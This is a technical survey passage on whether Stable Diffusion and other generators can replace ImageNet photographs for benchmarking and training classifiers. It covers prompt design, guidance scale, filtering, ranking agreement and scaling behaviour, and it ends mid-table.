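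| Test images | Accuracy of the photograph-trained classifier | Spread within a class (photographs = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 80.8% | 1 |
| Synset names as prompts | 68.5% | not measured |
| 105 prompts reworded | 72.2% | 0.41 |
| Reworded prompts, guidance scale 2.5 | 59.2% | 0.69 |
| A different prompt for every image | 50.9% | 0.84 |

The spread is the average squared distance of the images from the centre of their class in CLIP's feature space. The prompts for the last row combined each class name with random words such as "ugly", "large" or "overexposed". The sets on which the classifier scored lower were also better for training. Classifiers trained on the last three sets reached 26.3%, 43.4% and 45.3% accuracy on photographs, in table order.

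### The text encoder and the diffusion process

Marwood and colleagues name four limits on generated images as training data: ambiguous prompts, a guidance scale that ties images too closely to the prompt, too little variety from the diffusion process, and concepts the system cannot represent. They also tried to separate the text encoder's errors from those of the diffusion process.

They counted an image as correct if its CLIP embedding was closer to the embedding of its own class's prompt than to that of any other class's prompt. At a guidance scale of 2.5, 74.9% of the images were correct. When they replaced each prompt's embedding with the average embedding of the images generated from it, the figure rose to 82.0%. They attribute the 7.1-point increase to a shift in meaning, in which the images of a class move away from its prompt as a group.

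The remaining 18.0% of the images lay closer to another class's average than to their own class's. All images of a class came from the same prompt, so only the randomness of the diffusion process could have scattered them. Marwood and colleagues conclude that diffusion causes more of the error than CLIP does. But when they ran the same test on ImageNet photographs, with averages taken from photographs, only 75.1% were closest to their own class's average. Real classes overlap more than generated ones in this space, so much of the 18.0% may be variety that a good substitute for photographs should have.

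For some classes the text encoder seems to be at fault. Only 14% of ImageNet's hammer photographs lay closest to the prompt for "hammer", compared with 70.1% of photographs over all classes. The share was 16% for the generated hammers, most of which did not resemble any coherent object. For "nail", Stable Diffusion produced screws, nuts and bolts, and 84% of these images lay closest to the "nail" prompt, compared with 58% of the real nail photographs. Here the diffusion process followed the text encoder's output, which was partly wrong. The evidence is not conclusive, because the matches were measured with CLIP's own image encoder. If that encoder represents pictures of hammers badly, the result looks the same as if the text encoder had represented the word badly.

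### A test of the classifier

Bansal and Grover started from the opposite assumption and used their 50,000 generated test images to compare classifiers. The last column of the table shows the change in accuracy after they removed every image, real or generated, whose CLIP similarity to "a photo of a [class]" was below 0.3.

| Classifier | Photographs | Generated images | Change | Change after filtering |
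|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 | 79.3% | 55.9% | −23.4 | −17.6 |
| ViT-L | 88.5% | 66.2% | −22.3 | −12.1 |
| MaxViT-XL | 88.3% | 68.6% | −19.7 | −14.6 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 81.3% | 64.1% | −17.2 | −12.3 |
| CLIP, without ImageNet training | 68.3% | 71.9% | +3.6 | +2.5 |
| ResNeXt-101, trained on photographs and generated images | 80.4% | 89.0% | +8.6 | +6.0 |

They describe the loss of about 20 points as a sign that standard classifiers are fragile, but that interpretation requires $v$ to be close to 1. They had twenty computer science graduate students look at 40 images from 10 ImageNet classes, without knowing their source, and judge whether each image contained its class. The average share judged to contain the class was 0.96 for photographs and 0.86 for images generated from class names.

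If we take these figures as $v$ and assume $b = 0$, accuracy on correct images in the first four rows is still 10 to 18 points lower for generated images than for photographs. By this estimate, wrong images explain some but not most of the drop. The estimate is rough because the 40 images covered photographs and three ways of generating images, with only ten of each. A student who knows French might also accept a butterfly as a "papillon", which is a dog breed in ImageNet.

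The prompts explain more, because about four in ten of Bansal and Grover's caption templates ask for a drawing, a toy, a tattoo, an origami figure or some other stand-in for the real object. A classifier that fails on an origami whippet has a weakness, but ImageNet's validation photographs hardly test for it. The generated set is therefore closer to a test under distribution shift than to a replacement for the validation set.

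CLIP's result shows how a classifier can benefit from the generator's mistakes. CLIP, which was not trained on ImageNet, had the lowest accuracy on photographs, but on generated images it beat every other classifier that had not trained on them. Bansal and Grover point out that Stable Diffusion contains a CLIP encoder, so generator and classifier tend to agree. In the formula, CLIP has a high $b$. It classifies generated pictures of screws and bolts as nails because the text encoder that guided their generation makes the same mistake.

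A classifier trained on generated images can easily learn their consistent mistakes. If every image for "papillon" shows a butterfly, it will learn to call butterflies papillons. So although a classifier trained on similar images recognises 89.0% of the images in the last row of the table, this doesn't show that the images are accurate. Marwood and colleagues trained a classifier only on images from their original prompts, and it recognised 98.5% of new images made from the same prompts but only 23.0% of photographs. Adamkiewicz and colleagues got similar results for many generators, with up to 99.2% on images from the same source.

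### Learning a class from its photographs

Another way to raise $v$ is to show the generator what ImageNet means by each label. Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Dataset Interfaces*, did this with Textual Inversion, a method that adds a new "word" to the generator's vocabulary. They kept all the weights of Stable Diffusion fixed and searched for a vector $u_y$ that makes the generator as good as possible at removing noise from the training photographs of class $y$:

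$$u_y = \arg\min_u \; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c(u))\rVert^2$$

This is Stable Diffusion's training objective, except that the latents $z_t$ come from photographs of one class and $c(u)$ encodes a caption such as "a photo of a S", where $u$ is the vector for the made-up word S. After 3,000 optimisation steps per class, they had 1,000 new words, one for each ImageNet class. They call the result ImageNet*. A prompt can combine these words with ordinary English, as in "a photo of a S in the grass".

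Counterfactual images are meant to match the original dataset except for one chosen change. When Vendrow and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion with "a photo of a plate in the grass", a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet recognised only 2% of the images, because Stable Diffusion draws empty plates, while plates in ImageNet usually have food on them. With the learned word for "plate", accuracy was 90% without grass and 75% with it. When they used the learned word to generate empty plates, accuracy fell to 6%. They also photographed a real plate with and without food, on a table and in grass, to confirm that emptiness was the problem.

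Both the generator and the classifier contributed to the 2% result. The generator had changed two things when the prompt asked for one, and the classifier had learned to rely on food to recognise a plate. The first result alone would have suggested that the grass was the cause.

Vendrow and colleagues then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to select the images that contained the right class and those that showed the requested change. In both tasks, the workers selected images from ImageNet* more often than images from the Bing search engine. Images retrieved from LAION-5B showed the change about as often as those from ImageNet* but more often lacked the object. In a benchmark of 23 changes, two with a similar average effect could still affect classifiers differently. Classifiers that did better on unchanged images also did clearly better on objects "in the water", but hardly better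 under "studio lighting".

In a later test, *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) generated 200 images for each of 100 random classes. The learned words also brought the images closer to ImageNet than plain class names did, lowering the FID from 33.8 to 27.1, and raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 68% to 74%.

### Filtering out the wrong images

Even with learned words, some generated images lack their object, especially when the prompt also asks for snow or water. Researchers usually remove these images with CLIP, but this biases the test set. Dünkel and colleagues labelled a set of generated images by hand and tested a filter that uses only CLIP's similarity between image and prompt. It removed 90% of the images that didn't show their class, but also 36% of those that did. The good images it removed tended to be hard to classify, so the filtered set made a ResNet-50 look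 more robust than it was.

Their own filter makes four checks, two of an image's similarity to a text and two of its similarity to the unchanged image, and discards the image if it fails at least two. It removed 88% of the bad images and only 12% of the good ones, and ResNet-50's accuracy on the remaining images was close to its accuracy on the hand-labelled set. Bansal and Grover used the simpler kind of filter, which raised ResNeXt-101's accuracy on real photographs from 79.3% to 90.8%. This suggests that it removes many difficult images, so the smaller drops after filtering may understate the problem.

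### ImageNet-D and the selection of hard images

The lowest scores in this line of work come from *ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a test set chosen to be hard. The researchers used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate images of everyday objects against 468 backgrounds, with 47 textures and in 32 materials, such as a backpack in a wheat field or one made of leather. CLIP ViT-L/14 recognised about 94% to 96% of the initial images, compared with 74.64% of ImageNet photographs.

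Zhang and colleagues then kept only the images that four surrogate models all got wrong. Three of these models were versions of CLIP, and the fourth was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. This step also raises the proportion of images in which the generator made a mistake. If 30 of 1,000 images show the wrong object, and the surrogates fail on all 30 plus 20 correct but difficult images, the share of images showing the wrong object rises from 3% to 60%. Graduate students and then 679 qualified Mechanical Turk workers therefore checked the selected images. The final set has 4,835 images in 113 classes.

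A ResNet-101's accuracy fell from 67.66% on ImageNet to 12.64% on ImageNet-D, and a ViT-L/16's fell from 68.67% to 9.27%. The surrogate models used to select the images score zero by construction, so accuracy on ImageNet-D depends heavily on how strict the selection is. Using more surrogates also lowered the accuracy of models not used in the selection, although the decline slowed after four surrogates.

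As a control, Zhang and colleagues applied the same selection to ImageNet photographs. The table includes LLaVa and MiniGPT-4, which answer questions about images.

| Model | All ImageNet photographs | Photographs that the surrogates missed | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67.95% | 11.09% | 21.9% |
| LLaVa | 79.32% | 41.43% | 49.65% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.77% | 65.22% | 71.96% |

They conclude that generated images can reveal failures about as well as photographs can. But the control also shows that selection alone produces drops of this size, since the selected photographs were even harder than the generated images. The fall of up to 60 points on ImageNet-D is therefore weak evidence that unusual backgrounds or materials confuse classifiers. LLaVa's score is also less impressive than it looks, because the question-answering models chose between only two classes, the correct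 one and the wrong one that CLIP ViT-L/14 rated most likely, so guessing would give 50%.

### Does a generated test set rank classifiers correctly?

A test set with misleading absolute scores can still be useful if it puts classifiers in the right order. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) treats this as the minimum requirement for a generated benchmark and measures it with Spearman's rank correlation:

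$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s positions in the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1, and reversed rankings give −1.

The first five classifiers in Bansal and Grover's table did not train on generated images. The correlation between their rankings on photographs and on generated images is −0.1, but it is 0.8 without the CLIP model that had no ImageNet training. The formula at the start of this section explains the difference. When $b$ is close to zero for every classifier, wrong images lower all the scores by the same proportion and the order stays the same. CLIP has a high $b$, so its score does not fall by the same proportion as the others.

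ImageNet-D gives a weaker ranking. Across 25 models, Zhang and colleagues found that those with higher accuracy on ImageNet tended to have higher accuracy on ImageNet-D. Much of this trend reflects differences between types of model. In their main table, classifiers trained on ImageNet score 8% to 13%, CLIP models about 22%, and question-answering models 50% to 72% on an easier two-way choice. Among the seven classifiers trained on ImageNet, the rank correlation is only 0.43. Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers and found that rankings changed with the type and strength of the shift, so a ranking from a single generated test set may not hold elsewhere.

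Evidence from other tasks is similarly mixed. *Differentially Private Diffusion Models Generate Useful Synthetic Images* (2023) reports that models ranked similarly on generated and real CIFAR-10 test images, but that the best settings within one family of models were hard to identify. In *Model Selection of Anomaly Detectors in the Absence of Labeled Validation Data* (2023), generated images ranked detectors well when the task was to tell one kind of bird or flower from all the others, but when the task was to tell it from its closest relative, they worked only for flowers. Both results suggest that generated images separate very different models more reliably than similar ones.

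The agreement between two real test sets is a fairer standard for a synthetic test set than perfect agreement. *Is Synthetic Dataset Reliable for Benchmarking Generalizable Person Re-Identification?* (2022) compares rankings of systems that recognise the same person in pictures from different cameras. The average rank agreement was 0.892 between a synthetic and a real test set, and 0.891 between two real ones. A similar comparison for ImageNet would measure how well a generated validation set and a second set of real photographs each agree with the original validation set.

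No score on generated images can guarantee good performance on photographs. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, consider a two-class problem in which some real images lie outside the region that the generator covers. A classifier could give the best answer wherever the generator produces images and the opposite answer everywhere else. It would do as well as possible on generated images but as badly as possible on the uncovered photographs, and no amount of generated data could distinguish it from a good classifier. This remains true even if the distributions of real and generated images are very close, provided that the classifier can switch its answer abruptly between almost identical images.

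Odunlami and colleagues found such a classifier in practice, using 32,200 generated counterparts of ImageNet photographs from four current generators. It had an error of 0.5% on generated images and 99.25% on photographs. By contrast, networks they trained in the ordinary way had positively correlated errors on the two kinds of image. These networks had trained on generated images, so the result applies only indirectly to classifiers trained on photographs.

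A generated test set is most trustworthy for measuring how much one change hurts a classifier that shares no component with the generator or the filter. If $b$ is near zero and $v$ is the same with and without the change, $v$ cancels out of the ratio of the two accuracies. For plates in ImageNet*, that ratio is 75/90, or 0.83, whatever the value of $v$. But $v$ often falls as the prompt becomes more unusual. In Vendrow and colleagues' benchmark, 92.6% of the unchanged images passed the filter, compared with 60.1% of the images of objects in water. People therefore need to check a sample of images for every change, and ImageNet accuracy itself still has to be measured on photographs.

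## Classifiers trained on generated images, tested on photographs

To measure how useful generated images are for training, researchers train a classifier on them alone and test it on photographs. A generated image can show its class clearly and still add very little to a classifier's training, for instance because the other thousand images of that class look much like it. Later studies often compare their results with those of Sariyildiz and colleagues, who ran this experiment on ImageNet.

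### A generated copy of ImageNet

They assumed that a researcher has the class names and Stable Diffusion 1.4 but no training photographs. The generated training set kept ImageNet's uneven class sizes. Each image took 50 denoising steps and measured 512 by 384 pixels, roughly the shape of an average ImageNet photograph. They trained a ResNet-50 on these images for 100 epochs (passes through the training set) and tested it on the validation photographs. The network started from random weights, because pretraining on photographs would have given it knowledge that the generated images did not supply.

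Most of the comparisons use ImageNet-100, and even this subset takes a lot of computing time. *Mind the Gap Between Synthetic and Real* (2024), which reuses the set-up, reports more than 73 hours on a single graphics processor to generate one copy of ImageNet-100 and more than 56 hours to train a classifier on it. The same network, trained in the same way on the real ImageNet-100 photographs, reaches 87.4% accuracy.

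### Four ways to word the prompt

The simplest prompt was the class name, given as all the names WordNet lists for the synset, such as "robin, American robin, Turdus migratorius". A second version added the parent category, such as "ship" for "pirate ship". Another added the WordNet definition instead ("a ship that is manned by pirates"). For the last version, Sariyildiz and colleagues followed the name and parent category with "inside" and a scene name, using 365 scene names from Places, a dataset of labelled scene photographs.

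The WordNet text mainly corrects meanings. Besides the butterflies for "papillon", the bare names produced wrong images for "wing" and some wrong ones for "green mamba" (a snake, but also a car) and "walking stick" (an insect in ImageNet). Adding the parent category usually fixed such cases, but it sometimes introduced new errors. WordNet's parent for "shih-tzu" is "toy dog", and with that prompt Stable Diffusion often drew dog-shaped toys. Adding "shed" to "boathouse" produced sheds on dry land.

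The scenes are meant to add variety, but they make the images less accurate. In some images the object is missing, with only a trace of it in the background, such as green shirts for "green mamba" or a reddish produce stand for "red fox". Sariyildiz and colleagues accepted these images, reasoning that they act like the random distortions people often apply to training images.

| Prompt (ImageNet-100) | Guidance scale 7.5 | Guidance scale 2.0 | Gain in points |
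|---|---|---|---|
| Class name | 43.1% | 63.5% | 20.4 |
| Class name and parent category | 46.9% | 63.4% | 16.5 |
| Class name and definition | 47.9% | 64.8% | 16.9 |
| Class name and parent category inside a scene | 51.5% | 63.1% | 11.6 |

At the default guidance scale of 7.5, better wording of the prompt raised accuracy by up to 8.4 points. Lowering the scale to 2.0 raised accuracy by more than that for every prompt, and the worst prompt at 2.0 beat the best one at 7.5 by 11.6 points. At 2.0, the four prompts scored within 1.7 points of each other. Their order at that scale means little, because ImageNet-100 has only 5,000 validation photographs and each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points.

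In *Supplementary Material for Fake it till you make it*, Sariyildiz and colleagues report that scales from 1 to 3 all work well. Prompt wording can still lower accuracy at a scale of 2.0, where prompts beginning with "a photo of" gave only 59.5% and those beginning with "an image of" gave 58.3%.

### Why the guidance scale matters more than the wording

The variety within a generated class has two sources, and a standard identity from statistics separates them. If $x$ is a feature of an image, $y$ its class and $c$ the prompt, then

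$$\operatorname{Var}(x\mid y) = \mathbb{E}_c\big[\operatorname{Var}(x\mid c)\big] + \operatorname{Var}_c\big(\mathbb{E}[x\mid c]\big)$$

The images generated for a class can vary in two ways. Images that share a prompt differ only because of the random starting noise, and the average image can also differ between prompts. The name, parent and definition prompts use one text for the whole class, so all their variety comes from the noise, and a high guidance scale reduces that variety. The scene prompts use 365 texts per class, which adds some variety that guidance doesn't remove. This fits the scene prompts' lead at a guidance scale of 7.5 and their smaller gain from lowering it.

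At 2.0 the noise supplies plenty of variety for every prompt, and the prompt also has less influence on the image. Under the guidance formula, the predictions for two prompts $c_1$ and $c_2$ at the same noisy latent differ by

$$\tilde\epsilon(c_1) - \tilde\epsilon(c_2) = w\,[\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_1)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_2)\,]$$

because the empty-prompt terms cancel. At a scale of 7.5, a change of wording pushes the sampler 3.75 times as hard as at 2.0.

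Fan and colleagues provide a check on this account. For each recipe, they measured recognisability, diversity and the accuracy of a ViT-B trained on 1.3 million Stable Diffusion images of all 1,000 classes. The templates in the table are 80 stock sentences such as "a photo of the large tench".

| Prompt (ImageNet-1K) | Guidance scale | Recognisability | Diversity | Accuracy on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
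| Class name | 7.5 | 0.780 | 0.541 | 31.21% |
| 80 templates | 7.5 | 0.687 | 0.670 | 40.26% |
| Class name | 2 | 0.603 | 0.718 | 47.82% |
| 80 templates | 2 | 0.510 | 0.790 | 49.88% |
| Class name and definition | 2 | 0.615 | 0.696 | 45.05% |
| Class name and parent categories | 2 | 0.569 | 0.713 | 45.19% |
| Class name, parent categories and a scene | 2 | 0.381 | 0.836 | 43.91% |

With the bare class name as the prompt, lowering the guidance scale from 7.5 increased both diversity and accuracy more than switching to 80 templates did. At a scale of 2, the scene prompts raised diversity further, but so many images no longer showed their class that accuracy fell by four points. The best scale also depended on the prompt: bare names did slightly better at 1.5 than at 2, while the 80 templates did best at 2. This is expected from the identity, since more guidance can be used when the prompts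 themselves add variety.

The two studies disagree about whether the WordNet text helps. Sariyildiz and colleagues gained four to five points from it at high guidance, whereas Fan and colleagues found no gain at any scale. At a scale of 6, Fan's name, definition and parent prompts all gave accuracies between 33.3% and 33.6%. Ambiguous names may be too rare to matter much over 1,000 classes. In the experiment described in the previous section, Marwood and colleagues found 105 classes that needed rewording. For the other classes, a definition adds little and narrows what the generator draws.

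### From 100 classes to 1,000

Because of the cost, Sariyildiz and colleagues tried only three combinations of prompt and guidance scale on ImageNet-1K. The definition prompt gave 26.2% accuracy at a scale of 7.5 and 42.9% at 2.0, almost the same gain as on ImageNet-100. The scene prompt gave 30.1% at 7.5. For comparison, they cite two published ResNet-50 models trained on photographs, one with PyTorch's standard training recipe (76.1%) and one with a more heavily tuned recipe (80.1%). These models exceed the best generated-image classifier by 33 to 37 points, but neither used its training recipe, so the gap is not purely due to the data.

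The accuracy gap on ImageNet-1K is still much wider than the 23 points on ImageNet-100. Accuracy fell by 7 to 11 points for the networks trained on photographs and by 22 points for the network trained on generated images when the number of classes rose from 100 to 1,000. Each class in ImageNet-1K has, on average, ten times as many similar classes as it would in a random subset of 100. To tell similar classes apart, a classifier needs details that Stable Diffusion often gets wrong.

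Sariyildiz and colleagues illustrate this with two crab classes. The male fiddler crab has one claw much larger than the other, which is prominent in ImageNet's photographs. Stable Diffusion generated crabs for both "fiddler crab" and "rock crab", but the claw did not distinguish the two sets of images, and the crabs within each set varied in shape and colour more than a single species would. A classifier trained on these images has to separate the classes by some other difference, which may not exist in photographs. The researchers saw the same problem in many animal and fungus classes. Dog breeds were an exception, possibly because the web has so many pictures of dogs.

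The top-5 accuracies support the same conclusion. For 27% of the validation photographs, the network trained on generated images ranked the right class among its first five choices but not first, compared with 17% for the standard network trained on photographs. Some of this confusion comes from errors in ImageNet's labels. Sariyildiz and colleagues cite an audit by Luccioni and Rolnick that found wrong labels on 12% of the photographs in ImageNet's wild-animal classes, so even a generator that depicted every species correctly would not match the dataset.

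### Captions as prompts

All the prompts so far describe a class, but Lei, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Image Captions are Natural Prompts for Training Data Synthesis*, wrote a separate prompt for every image. They used the model BLIP-2 to caption each training photograph, put "A photo of" and the class name before the caption, and generated one image from each prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.5. The prompt needs the class name because BLIP-2 may call both a tench and a goldfish "a fish", and because the caption doesn't specify which of the objects it mentions is the labelled one.

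On ImageNet-1K, at a guidance scale of 1.5, the captions raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 45.23% to 54.06%, compared with 79.56% when it was trained on photographs. A ViT-B/16 gained about as much (44.00% to 53.04%). Fan and colleagues also found that captions raised accuracy at a scale of 2, by seven points over bare class names, to 55.04%. At low guidance, then, text that varies from image to image in ways that suit the class still helps, while text that is the same for the whole class does not.

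Lei and colleagues also compared captions with basic prompts on ImageNet-100 at nine guidance scales from 1 to 7.5. Captions gave higher accuracy at every scale, by about 7 points at 1 and about 17 points at 7.5, where guidance had most reduced the variety of the images from basic prompts. But captions at a scale of 7.5 (44.92%) did worse than "a photo of" plus the class name at a scale of 2 (53.70%).

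Captions supply settings and activities, such as a spaniel in a Santa hat or a cat yawning on a couch. They also clarify ambiguous class names. Stable Diffusion often treated "jay" as a person's name until the caption mentioned a bird on a feeder, and it drew "baseball" as a game with a field and spectators, although the ImageNet class is the ball. Caption quality also matters. ViT-GPT2, another captioning model, wrote longer captions than BLIP-2 but used fewer different words, and at a scale of 2 its captions gave 57.04% on ImageNet-100, versus 62.38% for BLIP-2's.

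### What captions carry over from the photographs

A caption also tells the generator something about the photograph behind it. If $c_i$ is the prompt written from the $i$-th of a class's $n$ photographs, the generated class follows the mixture

$$q_{\text{captions}}(x\mid y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q(x\mid c_i)$$

The photographs are a sample from the real class distribution $p(x\mid y)$. If a third of them show the fish in somebody's hands, about a third of the captions will mention it, and the generator will produce that scene about as often. The prompts therefore contain information about both the kinds of picture in the class and how frequent each kind is, which is most of what a researcher with only a class name lacks.

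Lei and colleagues ran comparisons in which Vicuna-13B, a language model, either wrote captions from the class name alone or condensed the roughly 1,300 photograph captions of each class into 130.

| Prompts for ImageNet-1K, guidance scale 1.5 | Accuracy on photographs |
|---|---|
| "A photo of" and the class name | 45.23% |
| Captions that Vicuna wrote from the class name | 43.13% |
| Captions that Vicuna condensed from the photograph captions | 53.27% |
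| One caption for every photograph | 54.06% |

Vicuna wrote the prompts for both middle rows, and the version with access to photograph captions scored ten points higher. Part of that gap may come from the number of captions, since Vicuna wrote only 13 per class when it worked from the class name alone. The examples suggest that the content matters too. From the name, Vicuna put the tench in a pond, in a rice field and in an aquarium with colourful coral. The captions of ImageNet's tench photographs include a man kneeling with a large fish and a boy in a hoodie holding one. The captions also pass on ImageNet's oddities. The condensed prompts for "pirate ship" include a group of people in pirate costumes and a ship made of Lego bricks.

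In another control, Lei and colleagues captioned images generated from the basic prompts instead of photographs, then used those captions to generate the final set. On ImageNet-100, this raised accuracy over the basic prompts from 28.06% to 34.00% at a guidance scale of 7.5, but lowered it from 54.36% to 53.36% at a scale of 1.5. Captions of generated images can rearrange what the generator already draws for a class, but they also keep its mistakes. For example, one caption for "tench", a fish, describes a bench among trees and bushes.

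*The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) compares prompts written by a language model with two kinds of text describing real images from LAION rather than ImageNet, BLIP-2 captions and the images' original web text. It keeps only the 30% of generated images with the highest CLIP scores. The language model's prompts gave the best training images for ImageNet, whereas Lei and colleagues found the opposite order. The two set-ups differ in several ways, but one likely reason is that web images do not follow ImageNet's class distribution.

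The 54.06% result relied on captions of 1.28 million labelled photographs, and anyone who has those photographs can train on them directly and reach 79.56%. Fan and colleagues' best prompts that used no photographs, seven templates at a guidance scale of 1.75, reached 50.20%, which is a fairer estimate of what Stable Diffusion can do from class names at this dataset size.

Lei and colleagues reply that captions could come from books, websites or existing caption collections, so that nobody would need the photographs. They did not test this, and the result with LAION captions is not encouraging. They also argue that the method helps privacy, because the photographs themselves never reach the generator or the classifier. They tested this with a membership inference attack, in which an attacker uses the classifier's confidence to guess whether a particular photograph was in the training set.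 The attacker was right 58% of the time for a classifier trained on photographs and 50%, no better than chance, for one trained on images generated from captions. But the attack only tests for single photographs, so it would not detect the information about the whole class that captions are meant to pass on. It also leaves out the captions themselves, which may describe a recognisable person.

These experiments also use real photographs in smaller ways. Researchers who choose the guidance scale by accuracy on validation photographs use real labels, though only to set one number. Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, use real labels throughout training. Their method steers the generator towards images the current classifier is unsure about, and requests a new batch whenever accuracy on real validation photographs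 stops rising. Adamkiewicz and colleagues instead choose the final version of each classifier by its loss on generated images, but their detailed prompts are again captions of real training photographs, written by GPT-4.1-nano.

### One score, several possible causes

Generated-to-real accuracy is the most direct measure of substitution because it doesn't rely on a proxy for usefulness, but each result applies only to one complete recipe, including how the classifier is trained. Sariyildiz and colleagues trained on one large and eight small random crops of each image, a scheme from DINO, a method for learning from unlabelled images. When they used PyTorch's ordinary augmentations instead, accuracy on ImageNet-100 fell from 43.1% to 28.4% with images generated from class-name prompts at a guidance scale of 7.5, but only from 87.4% to 86.6% with photographs. The change in augmentation therefore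 widened the gap between photographs and generated images from 44.3 to 58.2 points, although the generated images were the same in both runs. The small crops may have helped by breaking up the large, centred objects that Stable Diffusion tends to draw.

For this reason, scores from different studies are hard to compare. Lei and colleagues used only cropping and flipping on ImageNet-100 and got 83.34% with photographs, four points below Sariyildiz and colleagues. With class-level prompts at a guidance scale of 2, the gap was about ten points. Some of that gap may come from the words "a photo of", which lowered accuracy in Sariyildiz and colleagues' study. Yuan and colleagues report that the generator's resolution also affects the result, even if the classifier sees every image at 224 by 224 pixels. Comparisons within one study that change only the images are much more reliable.

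Theory does not help much in finding the cause of a low score. Lei and colleagues prove that, for a classifier trained on generated images,

$$\text{error on photographs} \;\le\; \text{error on generated images} + \int |p(x)-q(x)|\,dx$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the distributions of real and generated images over all classes. The last term combines every kind of mismatch into a single distance. The proof also assumes that an image would get the same label in both datasets, which is false for a generated butterfly labelled "papillon". The bound therefore leaves out one of the faults that researchers most want to measure.

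Two of Fan and colleagues' recipes gave classifiers similar accuracy on photographs, 38.42% and 38.92%, for different reasons. The first prompted Stable Diffusion with sentences that a language model wrote from the class names, at a guidance scale of 2. Its images had high diversity (0.850), but many did not show their class (recognisability 0.315). The second used the class name and definition at a scale of 4, and its images were clear (recognisability 0.738) but too much alike (diversity 0.588). Lowering the second recipe's scale to 2 raised its accuracy to 45.05%. Lowering the first recipe's scale further would probably reduce its accuracy, because too many of its images already don't show their class.

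## How accuracy grows with the number of generated images

The classifiers in the previous section trained on about as many generated images as the dataset has photographs. A generator can easily make more, whereas somebody has to find and check each extra photograph. If a classifier learns less from a generated image than from a photograph, training on more generated images might make up for the difference.

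Sariyildiz and colleagues generated synthetic versions of ImageNet-100 that were 10, 20 and 50 times as large as the original and trained a ResNet-50 on each. They used their best recipe, which prompts with the class name and its WordNet definition at a guidance scale of 2.0.

| Training images (ImageNet-100) | Number | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, 1× | 0.13 million | 64.8% | 86.9% |
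| Generated, 10× | 1.3 million | 72.4% | 90.8% |
| Generated, 20× | 2.5 million | 72.4% | 91.4% |
| Generated, 50× | 6.3 million | 73.3% | 91.7% |
| Photographs | 0.13 million | 87.4% | 96.8% |

Generating ten times as many images added 7.6 points of accuracy, and a further fivefold increase added 0.9, not much more than the sampling error of about 0.6 points. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues list 13,000 training steps for the smallest generated set and 635,000 for the largest, so some of the gain may come from longer training. Even with 50 times as many images, the classifier scored 14 points below the one trained on photographs.

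### The power law

In many areas of machine learning, the test loss falls roughly as a power of the number of training examples $D$:

$$L_D \propto D^{-k}$$

The loss here is the cross-entropy, the average of $-\log$ of the probability that the classifier gives to the right class. A classifier that gives all 1,000 ImageNet classes the same probability has a loss of $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$. Taking logarithms turns the power law into a straight line:

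$$\log L_D = \log L_{D_I} - k\,(\log D - \log D_I)$$

Fan and colleagues set $D_I$ to 1.3 million, about the size of ImageNet-1K. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the height of the line at that point gives the loss for an ImageNet-sized set, and the steepness $k$, which they call scaling ability, gives the benefit of adding more. Any two points on the line are enough to calculate it:

$$k = \frac{\log(L_1/L_2)}{\log(D_2/D_1)}$$

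A small difference in $k$ can greatly change how many images are needed to reach a given loss. Suppose two training sets both give a loss of 2.0. If $k = 0.3$, using ten times as many images multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.3} = 0.50$, lowering it to 1.0. If $k = 0.1$, the factor is $10^{-0.1} = 0.79$ and the loss only falls to 1.59. Reaching 1.0 would then take $2^{1/0.1} = 1{,}024$ times the original number of images.

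The same formula gives a rough slope for error rates. In the ImageNet-100 experiment, the error fell from 35.2% to 27.6% over the first tenfold increase in generated images, a slope of 0.11. Between 10× and 50×, the slope was only 0.02. Even at a constant slope of 0.11, matching the 12.6% error of the photographs would have taken about 17,000 generated datasets the size of ImageNet-100, or two billion images.

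### Choosing recipes for the large sets

Fan and colleagues ran the largest study of this kind. They compared Stable Diffusion with Google's Imagen and Muse. Imagen removes noise from the pixels themselves, while Muse fills in the missing parts of an image's compressed code. Neither Google model is public, so they used versions trained on internal data.

They first generated 1.3 million images with each of 54 combinations of generator, guidance scale and prompt, and trained a ViT-B on each set. Accuracy was low when either recognisability (how often a classifier trained on photographs recognises the intended class) or diversity (the spread of features within a class) was too low. Raising the guidance scale therefore increased accuracy at first and then reduced it, and Imagen did best at a scale of 1.5.

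The two scores do not fully predict a classifier's accuracy. With the same kind of prompt, Imagen's images at a scale of 1.5 had a recognisability of 0.647 and a diversity of 0.719, and Stable Diffusion's images at a scale of 3 scored almost the same, 0.655 and 0.705. But the classifier trained on Stable Diffusion's images reached only 54.10%, compared with 61.51% for Imagen's. The images' features can vary by the right amount but in the wrong ways, which neither score measures.

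### Up to 64 million images

Fan and colleagues then varied the size of the training set, starting at 125,000 images and going up to 8 million for Imagen and Muse and 64 million for Stable Diffusion. They used the same training settings for photographs and generated images. The loss followed a power law up to about 4 million images, and $k$ was smaller for every generated set than for photographs.

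The paper shows $k$ only as a chart, but its appendix lists accuracies at each size on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of test photographs that covers the same classes but yields lower scores. The last column of the table is the slope of the error rate between 125,000 and 1 million images, calculated from these accuracies with the formula above. The captions describe real ImageNet photographs.

| Training images | 0.125M | 0.5M | 1M | 4M | 8M | 64M | Slope |
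|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 36.3% | 55.7% | 66.7% | – | – | – | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion, class names, scale 7.5 | 20.6% | 23.4% | 25.2% | 25.8% | 26.2% | 26.9% | 0.03 |
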